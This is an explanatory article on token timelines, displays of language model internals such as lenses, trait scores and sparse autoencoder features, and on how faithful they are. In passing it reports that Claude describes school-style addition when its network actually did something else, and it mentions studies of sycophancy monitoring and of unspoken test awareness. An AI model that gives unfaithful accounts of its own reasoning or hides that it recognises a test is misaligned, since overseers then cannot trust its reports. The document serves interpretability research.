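# Token timelines of language model internals: design, fidelity, provenance and user trust

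## Tokens, activations and what a display of them claims

A token timeline is a display that runs alongside a text and shows, word by word, something about the internal state of the language model that processed it. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and continue it. Timelines can range from letters coloured red and blue to a paragraph of commentary for every word. Researchers build them to follow what happens inside a model between a question and its answer, which the written output often leaves out.

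A model's prompt and answer can leave out an intermediate step in its processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which describes experiments on the AI company's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8". It has to get from the webs to the spider and then from the spider to its legs, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's researchers could recover "spider" from the model's internal numbers partway through the processing, and when they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered "6".

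### From words to numbers

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The spider prompt has eleven words, so it takes up eleven positions if each word is one token. At each position, the model keeps a long list of numbers and revises it at every layer, or stage, of the computation. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's account, the list at the first layer encodes little more than which token is at that position, and multiplying the list at the last layer by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token the model might write next. Researchers mostly want to see what happens in the layers between these two.

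An activation is this list of numbers at one token and one layer. A model with 32 layers has 352 activations for the spider prompt, in a grid of eleven columns and 32 rows, and each activation may contain several thousand numbers. Information in the grid travels only forward along the text, so the activation at "legs" cannot depend on "webs", which comes later. A reader would therefore have good reason to be suspicious of a display that put "spider" in the column for "legs", though the word would make sense in the column for "webs" or "is". One practical argument for laying results out in text order is that it lets readers make this check.

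A token timeline displays readings of a model's activations along the sequence of tokens, where a reading is any value or word that a fixed rule computes from an activation. Some timelines also carry free text, which raises separate problems. A designer can show the whole grid or a single layer. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) uses a coarser axis, with one set of readings for each turn of a conversation, computed from the activation at the last token of the user's message. In any layout, the grid's cells contain numbers, and any word on the screen, such as "spider", comes from a procedure that somebody chose.

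### Three kinds of content that look alike

The simplest displays show numbers copied directly from the model. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents a browser-based program for researchers that draws a model's computation as a graph of tokens and layers. While the model processes a sentence, the program records activations (the values of individual neurons) and attention weights (which set how much each position draws on the others). A designer who displays raw values like these claims only that they come from the right model, token and layer. Anyone with the same model and text can recompute them.

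Readers can still misinterpret a raw value that is correct. Attention weights are a familiar example, and Tufanov and colleagues warn that a large weight may not mean a large influence. Their program therefore offers a second map, of contributions, calculated with a separate attribution method (a technique for estimating how much each part of a computation affected the result).

Anthropic's researchers obtained the word "spider" less directly, using a tool called the Jacobian lens that they had first fitted to data. To fit it, they ran a thousand prompts through the model, measured how a small change to an activation would shift the model's final-layer state at that position and later ones, and averaged the results into one matrix per layer. The lens turns any activation into a ranked list of vocabulary words. When "spider" tops the list, it means that an activation like this one, on average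 over contexts like those in the prompts, makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later.

A designer who shows a reading from a fitted tool is also responsible for the quality of the fit. The lens has a vocabulary of single tokens, so in its basic form it has no entry for a concept that needs two, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Readers who don't know that these limits come from the tool may attribute them to the model. The designer should also provide some evidence that the tool measures what it is labelled as measuring. Karny and colleagues, who scored a chatbot on traits such as empathy and toxicity, first checked the scores against system prompts written to produce each trait at ten known levels.

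Generated explanations are free text that a second model writes about an activation. The best-known recent method is the natural language autoencoder, or NLA, in which one model describes the activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows an explanation that includes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as if it came from the text under study, a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit that contained nothing of the kind. The training rewards rebuilding the activation, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) states that it does not explicitly reward explanations for being faithful, or even readable.

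A paragraph of explanation commits the designer to much more than a number does. It may contain five or six claims, some about the text and some about the model's "thinking", and it doesn't show which of them the activation supports. The model that writes the explanation also samples its words, so a second run on the same activation can produce a different paragraph.

The model that writes the explanation is also a language model, and it can supply the fact that spiders spin webs. If the activation from the spider prompt carried only the wording of the question, the explainer could still solve the riddle and write "spider", even though the model under study had not worked out the answer. The correct word would then be useless as a report on that model's internal state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks in the existing literature,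 descriptions of activations added nothing beyond what the describing model could get directly from the input text.

In practice, a single cell can mix these kinds of information. Sparse autoencoders split an activation into many learned directions called features. The strength of a feature is a fitted reading, but its name is usually a label that a person or another model wrote afterwards. A cell that reads "spiders, 4.2" (an invented example) shows a written label and a computed number in the same typeface.

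### Fidelity and plausibility

The most important distinction for judging these displays is between plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes this distinction, which predates the current tools. "Fidelity" sometimes means only how accurately a simple stand-in model reproduces the original model's decisions. For a timeline, it is more useful to define fidelity broadly, as the match between what the display shows and the model's internal state.

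That match requires both that the activation contains what the display shows and that the model uses it. A concept could be present in an activation and play no role in the answer. For the spider prompt, the swap experiment gives evidence of both, because replacing the pattern with the one for "ant" changed the number of legs in the answer. Most cells in most timelines have not been tested this way.

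A model's explanation of its own computation can be plausible without being faithful, even for simple arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel path works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in schools, adding the columns and carrying the 1. That is a correct way to add, but it isn't what the network did, and a reader couldn't discover this from the explanation alone. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from human explanations but learned to do them some other way.

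Feature labels have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random parameters, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the standard automatic scores for how well labels explain features were similar for both. Heap and colleagues still regard the scores as useful, but not sufficient on their own. Their result seems to support a slightly stronger conclusion about displays, that a screen full of sensible labels is weak evidence that the tool has found anything the model computes with.

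Jacovi and Goldberg think users can't tell faithful interpretations from merely plausible ones by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the interpretation. This is a little too strong for generated explanations, because some of their claims are about the text, which users can check. For example, if an explanation says that a couplet mentions a white jacket, anyone can read the couplet and look for it. The argument does hold for claims about the model's internal reasoning.

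A user study can show that a timeline helps people, which is worth knowing, without showing that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights tokens as the supposed reasons for a model's decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, and their own decisions improve, even though every highlight is false as a statement about the model.

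Demanding perfect faithfulness is the opposite mistake, because any interpretation simplifies the process it describes and will deviate from it somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, reported for a particular model and task or for a particular range of inputs. More than six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can assess it only through proxies and the conclusions vary across tasks and models.

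Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often a statement is right. For example, about 80% of explanations given with 80% confidence should be correct. For users, calibration means agreement between their judgement and some reference value. Karny and colleagues tested it this way with 246 people, who predicted and then rated a chatbot's behaviour. Over-trust is relying on an output more than its accuracy warrants. Someone who always acts on a display that is right 70% of the time over-trusts it, even though it may be the best display available.

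A low-fidelity display does the most damage when users trust it too much. Karny and colleagues describe a case in which a display shows low toxicity while the chatbot is behaving toxically, and call such transparency "actively misleading". A user with no display might have stayed wary. Expertise offers limited protection, since Jacovi and Goldberg point to earlier work in which even specialists placed too much trust in explanations that came with no guarantee.

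### From coloured letters to public websites

The first token timelines to attract wide notice showed raw values. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks, the type of language model that preceded today's, to predict *War and Peace* and the Linux source code one character at a time. They then picked single memory cells and coloured each character by the cell's value, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and decayed until the line break, like a counter. Another switched on inside quotation marks and tracked quotations about 230 characters long, although training could directly pick up dependencies of at most 100 characters.

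These pictures are persuasive at a glance. Karpathy and colleagues claimed that interpretable cells exist, and a handful of good examples is enough to show that, but the examples give no reason to expect that any other given cell is interpretable. A year later, *LSTMVis* (2016) gave researchers an interactive tool for following how such internal states change over a sequence of words, when it was still unclear whether the networks learned phrases, grammar or topics by themselves.

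In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article in the online journal *Distill*, Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018) presented a family of interfaces for an image-recognition network and ended with a section on whether users should trust them. They worried that a neuron may not mean the same thing from one image to the next, since they had found some that responded to a mixture such as cats and cars. They also worried that attribution methods may give results that depend on the path of the calculation, and proposed that the interface show how strong that dependence is. This is an early example of a fidelity indicator, which appears beside a reading and shows the user how well it matches the model's internal state.

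Olah and colleagues also preferred to label neurons with pictures rather than words, because words lose detail. Their network had several detectors for floppy ears, which differed in droopiness, length and surroundings, and the label "floppy ear" would have covered all of them. They also held that what users explicitly see in a trustworthy interface should not lead them to wrong conclusions about the model. This standard is stricter than accuracy, since a map of attention weights can be accurate and still mislead.

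For some years these remained tools for specialists. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring, visualising and steering the internals of AI models, did much to change that. According to the post list of its blog, *The Residual Stream*, the site's code became open source in March 2025 with the promise of interpretability tools "for absolutely everyone, for free". In January 2026, Neuronpedia and Anthropic released a demonstration that plots a model's activations along a single direction associated with its usual helpful-assistant character. By July the site offered ready-fitted Jacobian lenses for 36 models. Neuronpedia introduced them to lay readers with the spider question, this time on the open model Qwen, and "spiders" headed the list.

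Others have designed for people with no interest in research. In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab presents an interface that gives everyday users a glimpse into a chatbot's network before it writes anything. In October 2026, Neuronpedia added the Drift Calibrator, a collaboration with the same lab.

The NLA demonstration, which opened in May 2026, produces the most fluent output of these displays. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced it as a way to read a model's internal thoughts "in plain English", and in the same post made "confabulation" their word of the day. On the demonstration page, Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a visitor loads a scenario, such as a poem or a secret word, and selects a token to get an explanation of it. A standing notice warns that explanations can be unexpected or incorrect.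 The notice is accurate but too general to help the visitor judge whether a particular explanation is incorrect.

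## The readings computed for each token

Most timelines fill each cell with a short reading: a score for a trait such as empathy, a ranked list of words, or the names and strengths of a few features. These readings all work in much the same way, by measuring how far an activation points along a direction, which is a list of numbers the same length as the activation. They differ mainly in where the direction comes from.

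A high value can support three conclusions of different strength. The weakest is presence, the geometric fact that the activation has a large component along the direction. Decodability means that the component follows a concept closely enough for an observer to recover the concept from it across many texts. Causal use, a much stronger claim, means that the model's output would change if the component did.

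### Direction scores

To build a direction for a trait, researchers compare activations from responses that show the trait with activations from responses that show its opposite. Karny and colleagues did this for six traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. For each trait, they had Claude write 40 questions and five pairs of opposing system prompts (instructions given to a chatbot before a conversation). Llama answered every question under every prompt, producing 400 responses per trait, and another model removed those that didn't express what the prompt asked for. The researchers averaged the activations over each response, then within each group, and subtracted the opposite group's average from the trait group's. For sycophancy, the direction v runs from the average honest response to the average sycophantic one.

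The score of a new activation a is then

s = a·v / ‖v‖²

where a·v is the dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) and ‖v‖² is the squared length of v. Take an activation with only two numbers, a = (2, 1), and a direction v = (1, 2). The dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, the squared length is 1² + 2² = 5, and the score is 4/5 = 0.8. So the part of a that lies along v is 0.8 times v, or (0.8, 1.6). The rest of a, (1.2, −0.6), is at right angles to v and has no effect on the score.

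This formula puts the two group averages one unit apart, because the difference between them is v. A score of zero means only that the activation is at right angles to v, not that the chatbot is neutral. An ordinary response might score 0.3 on one trait and −1 on another.

Raw scores for different traits are therefore hard to compare, and a designer has to rescale them before showing them side by side. The usual way is to convert each score s to (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest), using the lowest and highest scores that the trait reaches, so that every trait runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that empathy and toxicity both have a raw score of 0.5, which a display of raw scores would show as two equal bars. If empathy ranges from −0.2 to 0.6 and toxicity from −2 to 2, the rescaled scores are 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for empathy and 2.5/4 = 0.625 for toxicity.

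The bounds determine what the displayed number means. To set them, Karny and colleagues wrote system prompts meant to push each trait to its extremes, simulated conversations under those prompts with the user's messages in ten random orders, and took the highest and lowest scores from any turn. An empathy reading of 0.875 would mean that the score was near the top of the range those conversations reached. It isn't a probability, and it would have been lower if any simulated conversation had scored above the existing maximum.

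### What the validation of the MIT scores covers

To check the scores against known trait levels, Karny and colleagues had Claude write ten system prompts for each level from 1 to 10, ran 20 questions under each prompt, and fitted a straight line between the requested level and the score. The line accounted for at least 90% of the variation for all six traits (R² ≥ 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit). Three people, one of them an author of the study, also rated 60 of the system prompts on the same scale. Their ratings differed from the intended levels by 0.99 points on average, so the prompts seem to have roughly matched those levels.

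The trait level is decodable, at least when a prompt spells it out. The test doesn't cover the chatbot's behaviour, because the score is taken at the last token of the user's message, before the chatbot has written anything, and is compared with what the prompt requested. The human raters also judged the prompts rather than the replies. A direction that only tracked how strongly the instructions talk about empathy would do well on this test, especially since the directions came from contrasting instructions. The regression includes no case where a chatbot becomes sycophantic over twenty messages without being asked to, which is what users most need to know about.

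The researchers also used the regression to choose the layer, picking layer 11 because R² was highest there. This probably makes the reported fit look slightly better than it is.

In a second check, closer to real use, Karny and colleagues simulated conversations using messages designed to bring out each trait or its opposite, and recorded how the scores changed. All the scores moved as intended, but by very different amounts. With an ordinary assistant prompt, messages that invited empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages that invited sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The messages may have failed to make the chatbot sycophantic, or the sycophancy direction may have barely registered the change. Finding out which would require an independent measure of the replies. A flat sycophancy line on a timeline is therefore weaker evidence that the trait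 is absent than a flat empathy line.

For causal evidence, Karny and colleagues rely on earlier work that linked directions of this kind to behaviour. This is a reasonable starting point, but that work supports the general method and doesn't establish that the sycophancy score at a given turn affected the reply that followed.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A direction score covers only traits that somebody thought to look for. A lens covers the model's whole vocabulary at once. The oldest one in common use is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes W_U, the fixed matrix that turns a model's last activation into a score for every token, and applies it to an activation h from a middle layer:

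logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation as the model would before its final step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method needs no fitting, but it treats the remaining layers as if they did nothing, as *U-Space* (2026) points out. That assumption is nearly true close to the end of the network but quite wrong further back. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the known consequences: the word lists favour certain tokens, they are unreliable in early layers, and the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

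One remedy, the tuned lens, adds a trained correction at each layer so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as "too good at its job". On a prompt where the model works out "Mars" on its way to the answer "red", the tuned lens gives "red" from about two fifths of the way through the network and ranks "Mars" lower, which makes it less useful for seeing the steps before the answer.

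The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers published in July 2026, estimates what the remaining layers do to an activation on average:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each number in the final-layer activation at position t′ changes with each number in the activation at layer ℓ and position t. E is the average over prompts, positions t, and every position t′ from t onwards. The researchers used a thousand prompts of only 128 tokens each, and ten prompts were enough to beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens in their tests. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

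A small invented example shows what the correction does. Suppose an activation is (1, 0), and the final layer uses the direction (1, 0) for "web" and (0, 1) for "spider". The logit lens gives "web" a score of 1 and "spider" a score of 0. If the later layers typically turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 0.9), the Jacobian lens applies that change before scoring, so "web" gets 0.2 and "spider" gets 0.9.

Averaging is the most consequential choice in the method. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to produce a word with the word's role in that prompt, and averaging across prompts keeps mostly the general tendency. However, the same matrix then has to serve every context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a first-order estimate of the outputs to expect later, and analyses the bias from using one linear map for a nonlinear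 process. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* covers a variant that sorts activations into eight clusters and averages within each.

The lens and the direction score are more similar than they look. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that the matrices combine into one direction per vocabulary word, and that the lens ranks words by the dot product of the activation with each direction. A lens list is in effect a ranking of thousands of direction scores, with directions that come from the model's own weights instead of from example responses.

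Anthropic's researchers compared the Jacobian lens with other methods on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken intermediate step. The Jacobian lens recovered that step most reliably in all six, but its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two lenses on the open model Minerva-7B, looking for words that the model represented but did not output. In the later-middle layers, the Jacobian lens found such words on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. The older logit lens seems a tolerable substitute where nobody has fitted a Jacobian lens.

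A fitted lens is specific to one version of one model. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, fitted a new lens for the version of Gemma it studied because the ready-made one came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

### What a list of words can express

Since every entry is a single token, a concept with a longer name is split across entries. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* extends the lens to longer phrases, but the list still doesn't show how its entries relate to each other. A cell with "spider", "legs" and "eight" would fit either a question about how many legs spiders have or a story about a spider that has lost one of its eight legs.

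A word can also appear in the lens's output because a related concept is active. Anthropic's researchers had a model read lists of animals, and after just the word "shark", the lens gave "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When the model read an 80-word list from one category, nearly all the words appeared in the output within the first few items, before the model had reached most of them. The model was probably representing the category, which the lens could only show as many of its members, rather than thinking of each word separately or foreseeing the words to come.

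In some cells, the researchers could make no sense of the top-ranked words. They don't know whether the cause is noise in the averaging, concepts with no one-word name, or real content that they failed to recognise. They also estimate that the directions active in the lens at any one time explain at most 10% of the variation in the activations, beyond what random directions would, so the list omits most of what the model represents at a given token.

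*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains comments on the work from outside experts invited by Anthropic. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of human consciousness inspired much of the work, were enthusiastic. They wrote that the lens gives considerable insight into what Claude "thinks" even when Claude doesn't report it. They were less convinced by the estimate that about 25 concepts are active at once. They argued that many entries are redundant and could be facets of one object or scene, so reading out single tokens may inflate the count. Anthropic's later analyses supported this view, finding only a few coherent ideas present at a time. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open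 model.

A word at the top of the list is evidence of more than its presence in the activations, because the lens is computed from the average effect of activations on outputs. The ranking does not establish that the model causally uses the word on the prompt in question, since the average comes from other prompts. The lens is a good source of hypotheses about what a model is doing, but confirming one requires intervening on the model.

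### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders start with neither a trait nor a vocabulary. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and one explanation is that models pack more concepts into an activation than it has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find those directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f(x), and its decoder adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, to rebuild x. Training minimises a sum that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives as

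‖x − decoder(f(x))‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is the total of all the strengths, weighted by λ, and it pushes most of them to zero.

Because of the penalty, a feature's strength can be zero even when the activation has a component in its direction. Suppose an autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The first two features could rebuild it with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, a total of 2.8. The third can rebuild it alone with a strength of 2, which incurs a smaller penalty, so the ideal solution sets the first two to zero. A direction score along (1, 0) would still be 1.2, but the third feature already accounts for that component. A zero for a feature is therefore poor evidence that its concept is absent. Some concepts can't get a feature of their own. The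 textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two concepts always occur together in the training data, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them.

To label a feature, a person or a model usually looks at the passages where it is strongest and writes down what they have in common. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature in a network that sorts news stories by topic. The feature is strongest on "bombs" and "weapons", in sentences about atomic bombs and nuclear triggers, so "nuclear weapons" would be a natural label. At lower strengths, it responds to troops on their way to Afghanistan and to a threat from Pakistan. According to the paper, a feature's strongest examples commonly have a clear focus and its weaker ones are noisier. A timeline shows features at all strengths, so a label based on the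 strongest examples may describe the weaker readings poorly.

The choice of texts also matters. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the strongest examples for a single neuron suggested conflicting interpretations depending on the dataset they came from.

Labels for abstract processes deserve the most suspicion. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that were much stronger on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which is how earlier researchers had found "reasoning features". No feature passed all the tests. They first took a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature, such as "wait", and inserted them into text with no reasoning in it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45%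 and 90% of the features. For the rest, a language model wrote counterexamples, some of them passages without reasoning that activated the feature and others paraphrases of real reasoning that kept the meaning but did not activate it.

Ma and colleagues also offer an explanation. They prove, for a simplified model, that the sparsity penalty favours a stable cue, such as the token "wait", over content that varies from case to case, as reasoning does. Their standard for a reasoning feature was strict, and reasoning may well be spread over many features, none of which tracks it alone. Still, a timeline that marks a token "reasoning, 3.1" based on a single feature may be marking the word "wait".

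A strong feature is present in the sense that the autoencoder needed its direction to rebuild the activation. Testing whether the labeled concept can be decoded requires fresh text that includes near misses. To test for causal use, researchers typically remove a feature and measure how much the output changes, but this can mislead too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines models in which a few enormous values dominate the activations. Features that help rebuild this dominant part have large effects when removed, and are often not the same ones when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. A large effect shows that the direction matters to the model's output, but is little evidence that the label is right.

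### Present but unused, used but not shown

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the clearest evidence that a word can appear in the lens without the model using it for the task at hand. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. The language's name, such as "Spanish", appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever Claude had to do with the passage. The researchers then replaced the "Spanish" component with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, which shows that the continuation did not depend on the component they had replaced.

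The lens can also miss something the model is keeping track of. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, Claude answered 46, and number words appeared at twenty positions in the prompt. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to 65 but had no effect on where Claude broke its lines. Someone watching the timeline during the line-breaking task would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't counting.

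The swap is a strong test when it succeeds. The researchers found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of its depth. This fits a model that first finds the animal and then its number of legs. It is also evidence against the objection that the direction for "spider" already contains a bit of "8", so that exchanging it for "ant" just inserts a 6. Failure is harder to interpret. On 50 two-step questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In related tests, failures were concentrated where the lens direction was already weak before the swap, so the model may have used the concept in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

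### The choice of layer

All of these readings depend on the layer. A single token can yield several different, equally correct words, and a timeline with one row could show any of them. In one of the Anthropic experiments, Claude had to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. At a token partway through "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in the earlier layers of the middle band, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it gave "edly", the rest of the word.

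The researchers place the useful range of the Jacobian lens between about 38 and 92, on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last. Below that range the lists are noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing to read or the lens can't read them. The MIT scores loosely suggest that other readings can work near the lower limit, since a requested trait was decodable at layer 11 of Llama's 32, about a third of the way through. *U-Space* also mentions a modified lens that reads earlier layers more cleanly.

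A display that keeps each word's best rank across layers will show more words than one that uses a single layer, even with the same model and text. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, about six of them at a time ranked high in the lens at one or more layers in the band, but only one or two did at any single layer.

This freedom makes it easy to find what one expects, because a reader hoping to see "deception" can search a long list at each of sixty layers. Some researchers guard against this by fixing the layers before they see any results. *U-Space* uses the layer two thirds of the way through every model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which looks for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so, averages over layers 24 to 58 of the 63 that have a fitted lens. It takes this range from Anthropic's published band, not from the cases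 under study. Sparse autoencoders leave less room for this kind of search, because researchers usually train one for each layer, and a feature at layer 20 has no automatic counterpart at layer 21. A designer who switches layers also has to switch dictionaries, which changes the labels as well as the strengths.

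## Laying out a timeline: axes, colour and linked views

Even after choosing a reading and a layer, a designer has far more numbers than fit on a screen. In a model with 32 layers, a conversation of 2,000 tokens fills 64,000 cells, and a lens can rank the whole vocabulary in each one. Every layout leaves out most of this data, so the right layout depends on which question readers should be able to answer without clicking.

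| Layout | Question it suits | What readers don't see at first |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured running text | Where in the text is this reading high? | Other readings and other layers |
| Token-by-layer grid | At what stage does a word appear? | Lower-ranked words in each cell |
| One line per concept | When does this concept rise and fall? | Concepts that nobody picked |
| Flow graph | Which tokens and components fed this prediction? | Weaker connections |
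| Turn-by-turn trajectory | Is the chatbot changing as the conversation goes on? | Everything inside a turn |

### What takes a click

Running text is the easiest layout to follow, because the words stay in their usual order. *TokenScope* (2026), a tool for studying models that write code, opens with the generated text and a summary of its statistics. One click opens a chart of every metric for each token. Selecting a token shows its confidence score and the alternatives. Another panel lists the earlier tokens it drew on and the later ones that drew on it.

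This layout also suits content that is too long for a cell. The NLA demonstration from Neuronpedia and Anthropic has no layer axis because it offers only one layer per model (layer 53 in Llama 70B, layer 41 in Gemma 27B). The explanation panel stays empty until a visitor loads a scenario and a token is selected, manually or automatically. Visitors will probably read only a few of the possible explanations, and they can't tell at a glance whether those are typical.

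Researchers also need to see the layers to find out at what stage a word appears. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) shows a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell contains the top word from a decoder similar to the logit lens, and a darker blue background means a higher probability. A vertical line separates the prompt from the model's own text. Users can also choose whether the cells decode the full activation or only what one part of the layer added to it, such as attention or the feed-forward network (which works on each position separately).

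This setting mattered in the main example. The researchers asked Mistral 7B to reverse 13843234, and it wrote 43234381, with an 8 and a 3 swapped. In the default view, the wrong 3 was paler than the correct digits and emerged about a layer later. The missing 8 appeared only in the feed-forward output, in the fourth-to-last layer. When the researchers inserted an 8 into the model's state before the error, it wrote 432348313, which corrects the swap but adds a stray digit. This result is encouraging, but they knew which digit to look for and had many chances to find it, with four views of each of the 32 layers.

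Designers don't agree on whether layers should run up or down the vertical axis. Brunello and colleagues put the input at the bottom of the grid and the prediction at the top, while Anthropic's published code for the Jacobian lens draws the model's output in the bottom row. Anyone who moves between the two tools without checking the direction will read the layers in the wrong order.

Giving each concept its own line makes it easier to follow one word. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a viewer that starts with a grid of top-ranked words. Pinning a word adds a heatmap of its rank across the grid and a line chart of how that rank changes. In one example, the prompt asks Claude to count to five and introspect deeply. Claude just counts, but the pinned words "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, track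 its progress. These charts are easy to read, but users can cherry-pick the words, because a word gets a line only if somebody pins it, probably after seeing it near the top of a list.

A flow graph shows where a prediction came from. The LM Transparency Tool by Tufanov and colleagues first shows only the connections that its attribution method rates as important for the selected prediction. Clicking on a circle shows the top words for the activation at that point. Clicking on an attention line shows which attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in a layer) contributed most, and clicking on a feed-forward block lists the neurons that contributed most. Tufanov and colleagues put the connections before the components because many components perform their function only on certain inputs, so there is little point in examining them on others. In one example, a small model predicts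 the final year of a war that began in 1732, and the tool shows that a feed-forward block in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32.

InTraVisTo also has a flow graph, which shows percentages when the user hovers over a block. In the digit example, the block that produced the 8 had 1.7% of the flow, and the other contributions in its layer had at least 1.8%. Brunello and colleagues treat this as a sign that the block contributed slightly less than average. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point is very weak evidence, and readers may take it more seriously because the display is so precise.

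*Semantic Pathway* (Singh and Mueller, 2025) combines several of these layouts for GPT-2, a small older model. The tool first shows a strip of tokens. Clicking a generated token lists the earlier tokens that received the most attention from it, with larger type for more attention. Clicking one of those draws its path through the layers as a series of dots, and another click shows arcs for the attention at a single layer. Singh and Mueller call the quantity shown by type size "influence", although they acknowledge that attention isn't a causal explanation. "Attention" would be a safer label, since large type already suggests importance.

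For long conversations, designers can use turns instead of tokens as the timeline's unit. The Assistant Axis demonstration, also from Neuronpedia and Anthropic, lets users chat with a standard Llama model and a copy with capped activations, alongside a scale from "Role-Play" to "Assistant". BlueDot's *Persona Explorer* shows the same examples of persona drift using sparse autoencoder features, and adds a token-level view of individual turns.

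### Colour scales

Suppose a timeline has a row for each of two features. Over three tokens, the first feature has strengths of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02, and the second has strengths of 1, 5 and 2. If the designer divides each row by its own maximum, both rows become 0.2, 1 and 0.4 and look identical. On a shared scale from 0 to 5, the strongest cell in the first row gets 1% of the full colour and looks blank.

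Scaling each row separately shows where in the text a feature is strongest. A shared scale lets readers compare features, but only if the features have comparable units, which raw scores for different traits don't. If each row has its own scale, the designer should print the row's maximum beside it so that readers don't mistake a weak score for a strong one.

In a live conversation, scaling by the maximum also makes every earlier cell paler whenever a new message sets a new maximum, although the earlier readings haven't changed. Designers can avoid this by fixing the scale in advance from other texts, as Karny and colleagues do.

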